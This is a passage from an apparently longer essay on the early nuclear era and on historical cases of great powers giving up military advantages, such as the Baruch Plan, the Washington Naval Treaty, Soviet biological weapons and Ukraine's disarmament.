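In the example of the forty equal steps, two states could trust each other with a little at a time. The United States and the Soviet Union had different things to give up. The Americans would give up bombs, which they could rebuild, while the Soviets would give up secrecy, which they could not recover once American officers knew where their plants were. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection could have revealed enough to reassure the Americans without looking to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

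On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. This was a defeat, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed periodic inspections, with special inspections where cheating was suspected. In 1948 it offered to bring the ban and the controls into force at the same time, which removed much of the dispute about which should come first. But governments would still have run their own plants, and the Security Council would still have decided on punishments. Opponents at the United Nations continued to describe the Soviet plan as an unenforceable ban.

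### Would Stalin have accepted any plan?

Most historians who have used Soviet archives do not think Stalin wanted an agreement on international control of atomic energy. He ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for such control. In *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center), David Holloway examines cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, from late 1946. The cables show that both men followed the negotiations closely, but not that they wanted an agreement. In November Molotov suggested adding international inspection to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin approved within two days. But a scientific adviser had recently warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Holloway concludes that it made sense for Stalin to criticise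 the American plan while presenting a coherent alternative, since he also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly.

Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If that was Stalin's reason, each leader refused because he expected the other to refuse, and a more generous American offer might have mattered. But Stalin had other reasons that did not depend on what Truman offered. He opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, he did not seem to fear an arms race, and he thought he could catch up.

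Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that an agreement would have required radically different circumstances, such as equal military strength or much less conflict over Europe and Asia. They mention one historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. They also warn that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. Bohr's approach might have done better in 1944, before the bomb had destroyed two cities. But Stalin had already learned of the project from his spies and begun a small one of his own, so an admission from Roosevelt would have told him little new.

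### How much leverage the monopoly gave

Byrnes went to the London foreign ministers' meeting in September 1945 expecting the bomb to make the Soviets easier to deal with. Molotov joked about whether Byrnes had a bomb in his pocket, and conceded nothing important. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Byrnes later supported international control because he had found that the bomb was not helping him. The bomb did not make the Soviet Union withdraw from Poland or Romania, or prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

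In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut off the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent about sixty B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain. The press assumed they could carry atomic bombs, but none had been modified to do so. Stalin may have known how small the American arsenal was, since one of his spies, the British diplomat Donald Maclean, handled atomic matters in Washington. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

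The Berlin blockade is evidence, at most, that the bomb made open war less attractive to Stalin. The American monopoly did not stop him from starting the blockade. People who believe in atomic leverage can cite the fact that Soviet forces never shot down the transport planes, although they could easily have done so. But shooting them down would have risked a war with the United States, which Stalin had reason to avoid even without the bomb.

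Holloway argued in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin expected the Americans to use their nuclear monopoly to intimidate him, so he made a point of not seeming intimidated. The bomb probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak. A state that hopes to turn its advantage into concessions may therefore find its rival more stubborn.

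### The advocates of preventive war

Others thought the United States should use the advantage before losing it. In January 1946 Groves wrote that if Americans were ruthlessly realistic, they would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally. The air force generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured force to stop the Soviet programme. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot called for the United States to threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan.

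The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, took a similar view. For most of these years he favored threatening war to make Moscow accept international control, and he expected Moscow to give way. One listener remembered him going further in a speech, saying that the United States should attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Russell reasoned that the two powers would fight sooner or later, and that the war would be far worse if both were armed. John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, agreed. After his death, *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

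Like the declining state in Fearon's model, Russell and von Neumann wanted to act before power shifted, but they could not be certain that war would come. Russell's threat also required an attack that would work if Stalin refused, and the United States did not know where many Soviet plants were.

Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. It had too few bombs, and a limited strike would probably have turned into a general war, in which it would have been badly outnumbered in Europe. Even after cuts, the Soviet army had 175 divisions, while the Western powers had only about 375,000 troops occupying Germany and Austria and another 400,000 elsewhere in Western Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe estimate very roughly that such a war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens and at least hundreds of thousands of people in allied countries, and that the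 Soviet army would have occupied much of Europe for a year or more.

Americans were also tired of war and wanted their soldiers home. Many officials thought an unprovoked attack would betray the country's principles, and Truman seems to have agreed. In July 1948, with Berlin under blockade, he refused to give the armed forces custody of atomic bombs, telling advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon because it wiped out women and children. In September 1950 the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

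Finally, most officials thought they had plenty of time. Groves expected the monopoly to last up to twenty years, partly because he believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and had the industry of an "oxcart" country. One war plan assumed the monopoly would last until 1956. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that accurate reports of Soviet progress might have pushed the US government towards an attack, so Soviet secrecy, which did much to prevent an agreement, may also have helped to prevent a war.

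These explanations are hard to separate, but the years after 1949 help a little. In 1950 the United States had 299 bombs, while the Soviet Union had about five and no good way of delivering them to American cities. Truman still publicly rejected preventive war, even though support for it was growing and American soldiers were fighting in Korea. A shortage of bombs or a misjudgment of when the Soviet Union would get its own could no longer explain this. But Western Europe was still exposed to Soviet attack, so moral restraint was not his only reason for holding back.

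### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, nearly four years before the date the CIA had thought most likely. Spies had helped, and the device was nearly a copy of the Nagasaki bomb. The United States discovered the test only because aircraft picked up radioactive dust a few days later. Some officials had been so sure of the American lead that they had opposed setting up a system to detect Soviet tests.

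Americans now had to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds or thousands of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had one yet, so the Americans could still give up this advantage before it existed. In October 1949 Oppenheimer's committee of scientific advisers unanimously opposed a crash programme. Galison and Bernstein's *In any light* takes its title from the minority opinion, in which Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing" and proposed asking all countries to pledge not to develop it. The pledge would need no inspectors on Soviet soil, because developing a hydrogen bomb required a test explosion, which other countries could detect. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States could begin its own programme and rely on its atomic bombs in the meantime. The proposal avoided most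 of the problems with both plans of 1946.

The physicist Edward Teller had already given the opposing view in a 1945 letter to Fermi. He wrote that if the hydrogen bomb was possible, Americans could not prevent it and could only delay it by some years. On 31 January 1950 Truman met the three officials he had asked for advice. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when they said yes, he decided to go ahead. The meeting lasted about seven minutes. Secrecy had also limited the wider discussion. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had.

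The first American hydrogen device exploded in November 1952 with a force of about 10,400 kilotons, more than the entire stockpile of 1950. The Soviet Union tested a weapon that used some fusion nine months later, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been right and that waiting would have carried little risk. He may well have been right about the American side. The Soviet programme was already under way, and there is no sign that a pledge would have led Stalin to stop it. Still, the United States could have tested this by offering the pledge, which would have shortened its lead by perhaps a few years.

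### What people have concluded from it

The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not use it to attack or conquer anyone after Japan surrendered. Some people take this as evidence that a state can hold a dominant weapon without abusing it, and it does offer some support, because a more ruthless government might have behaved differently. But the United States did try to use the bomb for diplomatic advantage, and it never had an arsenal that could have disarmed the Soviet Union without heavy losses. Truman therefore never faced the temptation that worried Bostrom, and his conduct is weak evidence about what a government would do with a decisive advantage.

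Russell's admirers might say instead that the United States lost a chance to secure permanent peace. Suppose a preventive war would have killed 5 million people and a later nuclear war 100 million. Counting only deaths, the attack would have made sense if it cut the chance of the later war by more than 5 percentage points. Harmon's committee gave strong reasons to doubt that it would. The Soviet government would probably have survived and wanted revenge, and the United States would have had to occupy a huge country or attack again whenever the Soviets rebuilt their plants. There has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet test, although several crises came close. Even if that was partly luck, Russell was wrong to treat a great war between the two powers as certain.

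A third view is that the United States never seriously offered to share. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 not to throw away the American gun until the country was sure that nobody else could arm against it. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by then his administration had given up hope of an agreement, and that both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating for propaganda. In August 1946 Congress even cut off atomic cooperation by law with Britain, a close ally that had helped to build the bomb. Britain started its own programme and tested a weapon in 1952.

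Some of the American proposals to control the bomb were sincere. Oppenheimer's group believed in its plan, and Stimson was prepared to let Moscow veto American use of the bomb. But the government never put either proposal to the Soviet Union in its original form. Stalin would probably have refused both, so it is hard to say that Truman's caution prevented an agreement. It is easier to criticise him for passing over Bush's suggestion to store the bomb material unassembled. Truman could have done this without Stalin's consent, and it would have been a credible signal of peaceful intentions because it gave up the ability to attack without warning.

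## What happened to powers that did give up an advantage?

The United States lost its nuclear monopoly because the Soviet Union tested a bomb, so this is not an example of a power giving up an advantage. Six other episodes are closer examples. The most often cited is Ukraine's, although Ukraine was never a dominant power.

| Who and when | What it gave up | What it got | What the other side did | Did it suffer for it? |
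|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1922 | A lead in building battleships | Lower spending and a cap on Japan's fleet | Japan mostly kept to the battleship limits, then left openly | A little, if at all |
| United States, 1969 | Biological weapons | A treaty banning them | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme | No, though it faced a danger it could not see |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1991 | Most tactical nuclear weapons | Fewer weapons that someone could steal or misuse | Each answered the other, and Russia kept more | No |
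| Britain, 1895–1904 | Primacy in the Americas | Ships for use elsewhere, and American goodwill | The United States took over and gave little back | No, but others did |
| Soviet Union, 1988–1991 | Control of Eastern Europe | Savings, German money and arms cuts | The West cut its forces too, and later took in the former satellites | Yes, though it had other causes of collapse |
| Ukraine, 1994–1996 | Soviet warheads on its soil | Reactor fuel, money and promises | Russia broke its promises | Yes |

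### The fleet the United States did not build

Britain came out of the First World War with the largest navy and very little money to enlarge it, while the United States and Japan were still building. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) describes a 1919 proposal by President Wilson to add more than fifty first-line vessels to the American fleet, which would have overtaken Britain's. But the United States fell into a recession, voters turned against military spending, and in the summer of 1921 a new administration invited the other naval powers to talks, which opened in Washington that November.

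The treaty they signed in February 1922 stopped their building programmes. The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), in The World and Japan Database, allows the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy are allowed 175,000 tons each. According to an encyclopedia article, *Washington Naval Treaty*, the Americans lost 30 capital ships built or planned, the British 23 and the Japanese 17.

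Many Japanese officers hated the ratio. Their planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be at least 1.5 times the size of the defender's to win. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's if Japan had 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but 1.67 times if it had only 60 per cent. Tokyo still accepted 60 per cent, and American code-breakers had read the telegrams showing that it would.

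In return, Japan got an American promise not to add fortifications or naval facilities in the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians, so an American fleet in the western Pacific would fight thousands of miles from its nearest large dockyard. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong, but not for Singapore, which lay a few degrees outside the zone. The head of the Japanese delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that Japan would lose an unlimited naval race. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he recognised that limits on his own navy would bring a smaller and less threatening American one.

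The lead the Americans had given up depended partly on planned ships, and Congress might never have paid for all of them. The United States had also kept the shipyards and steelworks that made the lead possible.

Naval competition continued under the treaty. It limited the size of a cruiser to 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, so the navies built more of them. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this, but another in London in 1930 succeeded for a few years. The treaty also let each country turn two unfinished capital ships into large aircraft carriers. The Americans converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and the Japanese converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, both of which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. As Somogyi and Blanton point out, navies had nearly filled their allowance for battleships and hardly touched the one for carriers, so the limits encouraged them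 to develop carriers, which would later replace battleships.

After invading Manchuria, Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty system, and the limits on it lapsed at the end of 1936. It then laid down two excellent fleet carriers free of any treaty limit. Italy was building battleships heavier than the treaty allowed. The United States and Britain had two years' notice of Japan's departure but were slow to respond.

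StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* disputes American naval enthusiasts' long-standing complaint that the treaties crippled their fleet. By the early 1930s, the United States had two-thirds more battleships than Japan and about 80 per cent more heavy guns, so it had lost only a little of its advantage. The restrictions on fortifying bases may have done more harm, because Japan took Guam and the Philippines quickly after Pearl Harbor. But the United States was free to fortify both from 1937, and in 1939 the House of Representatives refused even to pay for harbour works at Guam.

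The agreement lasted about fourteen years, longer than most arms treaties between rivals. Battleships took about three years to build, and everyone could see them under construction, so a country could gain little by trying to violate the agreement in secret.

### The germ weapons

Biological weapons are much easier to hide. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological programme without asking anything in return. It destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that he did not need germs to deter a germ attack, because he would answer one with nuclear weapons.

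The decision also had a less idealistic purpose. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that American planners feared poor countries would make germ weapons as a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb, and that Nixon wanted to persuade those countries that such weapons were not worth having. The article calls this message misleading because secret American trials had shown the weapons could kill on a huge scale.

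Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the British draft had included on-site inspection and a ban on research, and that the Americans and Soviets removed both. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

A few months earlier, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme. It eventually had 40 to 50 research and production facilities, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Seven or eight plants could make thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the programme had proof-tested 13 agents. Its bombers could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China.

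The Soviet leaders' reasons for doing this are uncertain because the documents are still secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the decision partly to how the Soviet system bought weapons and partly to its biologists. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and scientists who wanted to bring in genetic engineering found that the army would pay for it.

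An American deception may have made matters worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false reports to Soviet intelligence, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The White House learned of the operation only in 1971, and it ended that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to break the treaty. But *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that he and Zilinskas wrote in their history of the programme that false beliefs about American work may have led to the huge expansion in anthrax production. Both could be right if, without the deception, the Soviet Union would still have broken the treaty but made less anthrax.

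A government that gives up an advantage in good faith gets little credit from its rival if its own spies are telling the rival that the government is lying.

The West learned the scale of the programme only when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected in October 1989. Over the next two years, American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to shut it down. Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and promised to end it, but he left the same officers in charge, and talks on inspecting the military laboratories collapsed in 1996. Three of these laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote.

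This is the clearest case of cheating among the six, and it did the United States almost no harm. American germ weapons would not have protected anybody from Soviet ones, and the nuclear arsenal deterred an attack just as well without them. The known victims were Soviet. At least 66 people died in Sverdlovsk in 1979 after anthrax leaked from a military plant. If the United States had given up something it depended on, a violation this large, lasting nearly twenty years, could have been fatal.

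### Two presidents and no treaty

In the summer of 1991 both superpowers still had thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells and short-range missiles for battlefield use. That August, hardliners failed to overthrow Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union began to break up. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* quoted an American official who called the scattered Soviet shells "a potential disaster waiting to happen".

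On 27 September, after only three weeks of intensive study at the Pentagon, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Yeltsin added to them in January. Neither side signed a treaty or agreed to inspections.

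Bush gave up little that he wanted. The United States had built its short-range nuclear weapons mainly to offset the Soviet advantage in troops and tanks in Europe, and Soviet forces were already leaving. By then, conventional explosives could do nearly everything these weapons had been designed for. Moscow had similar reasons. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, emphasise its fear of losing control of the weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus.

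Each government would therefore have been safer withdrawing most of these weapons even if the other had kept its own. The exchange differed in this respect from a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, where a player who holds back alone is worse off for it. Bush's announcement mattered because it gave Gorbachev a reason to act quickly and made it harder for his generals to object that he was disarming alone.

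Both sides also kept the option of reversing their withdrawals. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, the American pledge covered "normal circumstances", which implied that the United States could return the weapons to its ships in a crisis. The United States stored some of its naval warheads until 2010, when it decided to retire them.

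Without inspections, nobody outside Russia knows how fully it carried out its promised cuts. In 2004 American officials complained that it had not finished scrapping its ground forces' nuclear weapons. Outside experts now estimate that Russia has between one and two thousand tactical warheads and the United States about two hundred. That imbalance worries NATO planners, especially since Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine, but few of them want to bring back nuclear artillery shells.

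### Britain makes way

Britain's retreat from the Americas looks more like the surrender of real dominance. In 1895 the United States sided with Venezuela in its dispute with Britain over the border with British Guiana. Secretary of State Richard Olney told London that the United States was "practically sovereign on this continent". Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, rejected the claim, and President Cleveland told Congress that the United States should resist if Britain took land that an American commission decided was Venezuela's.

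The Royal Navy was still far stronger than the US Navy. But Britain could not easily defend Canada against an American invasion, and in January 1896 it was also quarrelling with Germany over South Africa. Britain agreed to arbitration, which in 1899 gave it most of the disputed land.

Other concessions followed. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to an equal say over any canal across Central America and let the United States build and fortify one alone. In 1903 the British member of a tribunal on the Alaskan boundary sided with the Americans against the Canadians. From late 1904 the Royal Navy cut its forces in the western Atlantic and the Pacific, and Britain soon handed its bases at Halifax and Esquimalt to Canada.

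Salisbury understood that this was permanent. In 1902 he wrote that Britain might have reduced the United States to a manageable size by intervening in the American Civil War, but that "two such chances are not given to a nation". He was describing, with some regret, a preventive war that Britain had passed up.

Britain could now keep more of its fleet near home, where the German navy was growing. It also gained American support. The United States entered the war on Britain's side in 1917, and American help was probably indispensable in the Second World War. No British government in 1901 could have counted on this help. American leaders went on treating Britain as a naval rival, demanded a navy equal to Britain's at the Washington naval conference, and as late as 1930 approved a plan for fighting a war against it.

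Britain's concessions worked partly because the two countries shared a language, had large trade and investment links and did not seriously threaten each other's homeland. The United States already had the larger economy, so Britain was giving up a position that would have become increasingly expensive to hold. Britain also conceded other people's interests. Canadians lost the Alaska boundary dispute. In 1904 Theodore Roosevelt claimed a right to police the Caribbean, and American troops went on to occupy Haiti, Nicaragua and the Dominican Republic for years.

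### The Soviet retreat

In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The next year, when communist governments in Eastern Europe lost elections or faced enormous protests, he did not use the troops who were already there. By the end of 1989 the Soviet Union had lost the Eastern European empire it had defended for more than forty years.

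Gorbachev had several reasons to give up control of Eastern Europe. The satellite states were expensive, and the Soviet economy was in trouble. Nuclear weapons protected the Soviet Union against invasion better than a buffer of unwilling allies could. He also seems to have expected reformed communist governments to take over and stay friendly to Moscow, which was a serious mistake.

The West reciprocated in part. Bush avoided gloating when the Berlin Wall opened. In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty limiting each to 20,000 tanks in Europe, with inspections. The Soviet side had to cut many more tanks because it started with more. Germany provided about 15 billion marks in grants and credit to help move the Soviet troops home and house them.

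But the Soviet Union's bargaining power shrank as its troops left. *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States* summarises Joshua Shifrinson's theory, which predicts that strong states will be more cautious about weakening a declining state that can still defend itself well. Shifrinson argues that Washington pushed harder once the Soviet position in Eastern Europe had collapsed. In February 1990 Secretary of State James Baker suggested to Gorbachev that if a united Germany stayed in NATO, the alliance would not move "one inch" to the east. Nobody wrote this into a treaty, and historians still argue about whether it was a promise and how much it covered. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and the Baltic states, which had been part of the Soviet Union, followed in 2004. Fearon's rising state behaves much the same way, without lying, because it can get more once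 it is stronger.

The countries that joined NATO had good reasons, mainly protection from Russia. The Soviet retreat freed about a hundred million people in Eastern Europe.

The Soviet Union lasted little more than two years after letting its satellites go. Their freedom encouraged the Baltic republics to demand their own, and alarmed the men who tried to depose Gorbachev in August 1991, including his defence minister and the head of the KGB. But a failing economy, nationalism in the republics and the rivalry between Gorbachev and Yeltsin might have broken up the country anyway. The danger that Pericles described came mostly from inside the country. No foreign army took advantage, and the former subjects did not take revenge.

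### Ukraine's missing keys

When the Soviet Union dissolved, Ukraine had more nuclear weapons on its territory than Britain, France and China combined. Euromaidan Press (2014) counts 176 intercontinental missiles, more than 1,800 strategic warheads and about 2,600 tactical weapons. The tactical weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the rest, and the last left in June 1996.

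Ukraine could not fire the nuclear weapons it gave up, because only Moscow had the codes. It is therefore debatable whether Ukraine ever had a nuclear deterrent. The German Marshall Fund's *Despite the Threat it Faces, Ukraine Was Right* emphasizes Moscow's control of the codes and concludes that Ukraine lost nothing it could have used. Ukrainian leaders did, however, gain bargaining power by claiming to own the weapons.

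Others reply that Ukraine could have gained control of the weapons. It already held them, and it had skilled engineers and a factory that had built some of the Soviet Union's largest missiles. Some experts thought it could have replaced the locks in a year or two. In 1993 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep a nuclear force, because nothing else would reliably deter Russia.

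Ukraine would have needed more than control of the codes. It had no plant for making new warheads and could not easily maintain the old ones. Most of its missiles sat in silos whose locations Russia knew exactly, so they would have struggled to survive an attack, the second of Wohlstetter's six hurdles. Russia might have struck during the year or two of work. Ukraine's economy was also collapsing, and Western governments would have cut the country off. A nuclear Ukraine might have been safer by 2014 if it had got through the 1990s, but keeping the weapons would have been a large gamble.

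In return for the warheads, Ukraine received reactor fuel from Russia and American money for dismantling the missiles and bombers. According to Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022), Russia, Britain and the United States also promised in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, and not to use or threaten force against it. None of them promised to fight for Ukraine. Russia took Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

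Ukraine's experience shows how little a written promise can protect a state once the country that made it can gain by breaking it. It offers little evidence about what happens when the strongest state steps back, because Ukraine was much weaker than its neighbour. Governments have noticed what happened, and any state now asked to give up a weapon in exchange for assurances can point to Ukraine.

### What a count of declining powers shows

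Six cases are a small sample, and historians remember these six because they were dramatic. In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) searched systematically for every great power since 1870 that dropped a place in the ranking of great-power economies and stayed there for at least five years. They found eighteen such declines and asked how often the state responded with retrenchment, meaning a deliberate reduction in the cost of its foreign policy.

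Pessimists expect declining powers to cling to their commitments or start a preventive war. The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a summary of the results, gives a different picture:

- Between eleven and fifteen of the eighteen retrenched, depending on how strictly one counts.
- War broke out near the change in ranking in between one and four cases.
- Six of the fifteen that retrenched later regained their former rank, and none of the others did.
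- Over five years, declining powers raised military spending by 2.2 per cent on average, against 8.4 per cent for the rest.
- Declining powers were 26 per cent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state.

The result about regaining rank is weaker than it sounds, because only three states did not retrench. If six of the eighteen states would have recovered whether or not they retrenched, the chance that all six would be among the fifteen that did retrench is about 27 per cent.

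In *Decline or Renewal?*, the historian Zelikow (2019) reviewed the sixteen-case book that MacDonald and Parent based on this work. He objects to measuring decline by economic output alone, because that method shows no decline in China, even during the famine of 1958 to 1962, or in the United States in the 1970s. He would rather look for times when a country's leaders believed it was declining, since they acted on that belief. But he thinks a list of cases three times as long would support the same conclusion.

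Perhaps these states pulled back only when it was safe. Haynes (2014), in *Decline and Devolution*, argues that a declining state withdraws from a region when a suitable successor can take over its responsibilities there, as the United States did from Britain. If so, the good results may be due to the successor. For example, if ten declining states have a friendly successor and ten have a hostile neighbour, withdrawal might harm one in ten of the first group and six in ten of the second. If only the first group withdraws, a historian who counts the results will find a 10 per cent risk, and a state with a hostile neighbour that relies on this figure will greatly underestimate its own risk of 60 per cent.

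MacDonald and Parent have a partial answer. They found that the speed of a state's decline best predicted how much it retrenched, and a state that is declining quickly has less freedom to wait for a safe moment. But such a state may retrench because it has run out of money, and that wouldn't show whether a state that could afford to keep its commitments would be wise to retrench.

Finding a successor can be dangerous. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) examines why the United States failed to leave Europe in the early Cold War, although President Eisenhower wanted to do less there. To leave safely, it had to arm its allies, especially West Germany. But a rival that sees a weak neighbour arming is tempted to attack before the neighbour is ready. The allies knew they would be the target, so they tried to keep the Americans in place.

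*The false peril of great power retrenchment* (Graefrath, 2024) argues that rivals gain when a power loses its authority over a place, and that a power can withdraw its soldiers without losing that authority. The Soviet Union withdrew all its troops from Romania by the summer of 1958 but kept control through the local government. The United States cut its forces in Japan and South Korea between the mid-1970s and 1992, and promised more aid to partly make up for the cuts. Of Graefrath's four types of withdrawal, only complete abandonment regularly lets rivals in. The Soviet Union tried a milder type in 1988 but ended up with abandonment a year later, so a government may not be able to choose which type it gets.

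A power that retreats can also become a danger when it recovers. Russia lost a war to Japan in 1905 and nearly fell to a revolution. It gave up its ambitions in East Asia, settled an old rivalry with Britain and rebuilt its economy and army. Zelikow points out that by 1914 this recovery had frightened Germany's leaders, while Russian ministers who had backed down in one Balkan crisis after another felt strong enough to stand firm in the next. Russia's retreat in 1905 had given its rivals no assurance about what it would do once it was strong again.

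### Should the United States pull back?

These findings matter most to the debate over what the United States should do with its own position. In *Don't Come Home, America*, Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth (2013) defend a strategy they call deep engagement: keeping America's alliances, stationing troops in Europe and Asia, and leading international institutions. They argue that critics greatly overestimate its costs and underestimate its benefits, and that a world without American engagement "is the devil we don't know" (quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *America the Strong*). In their view, American protection discourages aggressors and keeps allies from arming against one another or building nuclear weapons, and a power that provides security can get better terms on trade and other matters. They accept that the Iraq war was a mistake but deny that the strategy made it inevitable, and they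 think the defence budget could shrink somewhat.

In *Restraint* (2014), Barry Posen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the United States should withdraw most of its troops from abroad over several years and cut defence spending to about 2.5 per cent of national income. He argued that two oceans, weak neighbours and a nuclear arsenal make the country very safe, whoever dominates distant regions. In his view, rich allies spend too little on defence because Americans will pay, and some take risks with their neighbours that they would avoid if they were alone. He also argued that American power frightens other states and drives them to cooperate against it.

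The disagreement is mainly about what other countries would do. If Japan, Germany and South Korea calmly built up their own defences, Posen's plan would save a great deal of money at small risk. If they panicked, or if China or Russia attacked before they were ready, the savings would look trivial. Recent events partly support both sides. In June 2025, with Washington's commitment in doubt, most NATO members promised to raise spending on defence and related needs to 5 per cent of national income by 2035, as Posen would have predicted. But a few months earlier, Poland's prime minister had said his country should consider options involving nuclear weapons, which is what Brooks and colleagues feared.

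MacDonald and Parent's evidence weakens the general claim that pulling back invites attack. It cannot settle whether the United States could safely pull back, because the United States never declines in their data. It also only partly supports Posen's argument, because the powers they studied usually kept important commitments and moved their strength to where they needed it.

Even Posen wanted the United States to keep the nuclear weapons and the command of the sea, air and space that make it dominant. It could then return to Europe or Asia if one state threatened to conquer the whole region. Both sides of this debate therefore assume that the United States will remain the world's strongest military power. They disagree about where it should keep its soldiers and which countries it should promise to defend.

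### What the better outcomes had in common

The powers that fared well usually had a substitute for what they gave up. Nixon had nuclear weapons when he gave up biological ones, and Bush had accurate conventional bombs when he gave up nuclear artillery shells. When the United States limited its fleet in 1922, it kept the industry that could rebuild it, and after 1940 it used that industry to outbuild Japan many times over. Britain had no substitute for its squadrons in the Americas, but it could accept the power that replaced it there. The Soviet Union had neither a substitute for Eastern Europe nor a successor it could accept there, and the region aligned with its rivals.

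In 1969 and 1991, the weapons were also worth little to the power that gave them up. But Soviet generals wanted biological weapons badly enough to lie about them to their own leaders, so a state should not assume that a rival shares its low opinion of a weapon.

These conditions fit a decisive advantage poorly. Such an advantage is by definition worth a great deal. If its holder had an equally powerful substitute, giving up the original would leave it as dominant as before and reassure nobody. A friendly successor is hard to find when the next strongest power is the rival the holder fears most. Britain in 1896 had the stronger fleet but could not have imposed its will on the United States, and none of the other five could have dominated all its rivals either.

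A dominant state that wants only to be safe can give up its dominance if it keeps a secure means of retaliation. The Soviet Union lost its allies, its buffer and finally a quarter of its territory, but no foreign power considered invading it, because Moscow still had thousands of nuclear warheads that would survive an attack. Ukraine had no such deterrent when Russia seized Crimea in 2014. A state that steps down this way loses the ability to control others but is still protected from conquest. Its leaders can still lose power at home, as Gorbachev did.

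The Washington treaty is probably the closest parallel to an agreement made before anyone has a decisive lead. The United States was on course for naval superiority, and its rivals could see this coming. It gave up that prospect in exchange for limits on its own fleet and theirs. It could take this risk because a country would have found it hard to cheat by building a 35,000-ton ship in secret.

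## Can a dominant power make its restraint believable, or share its power?

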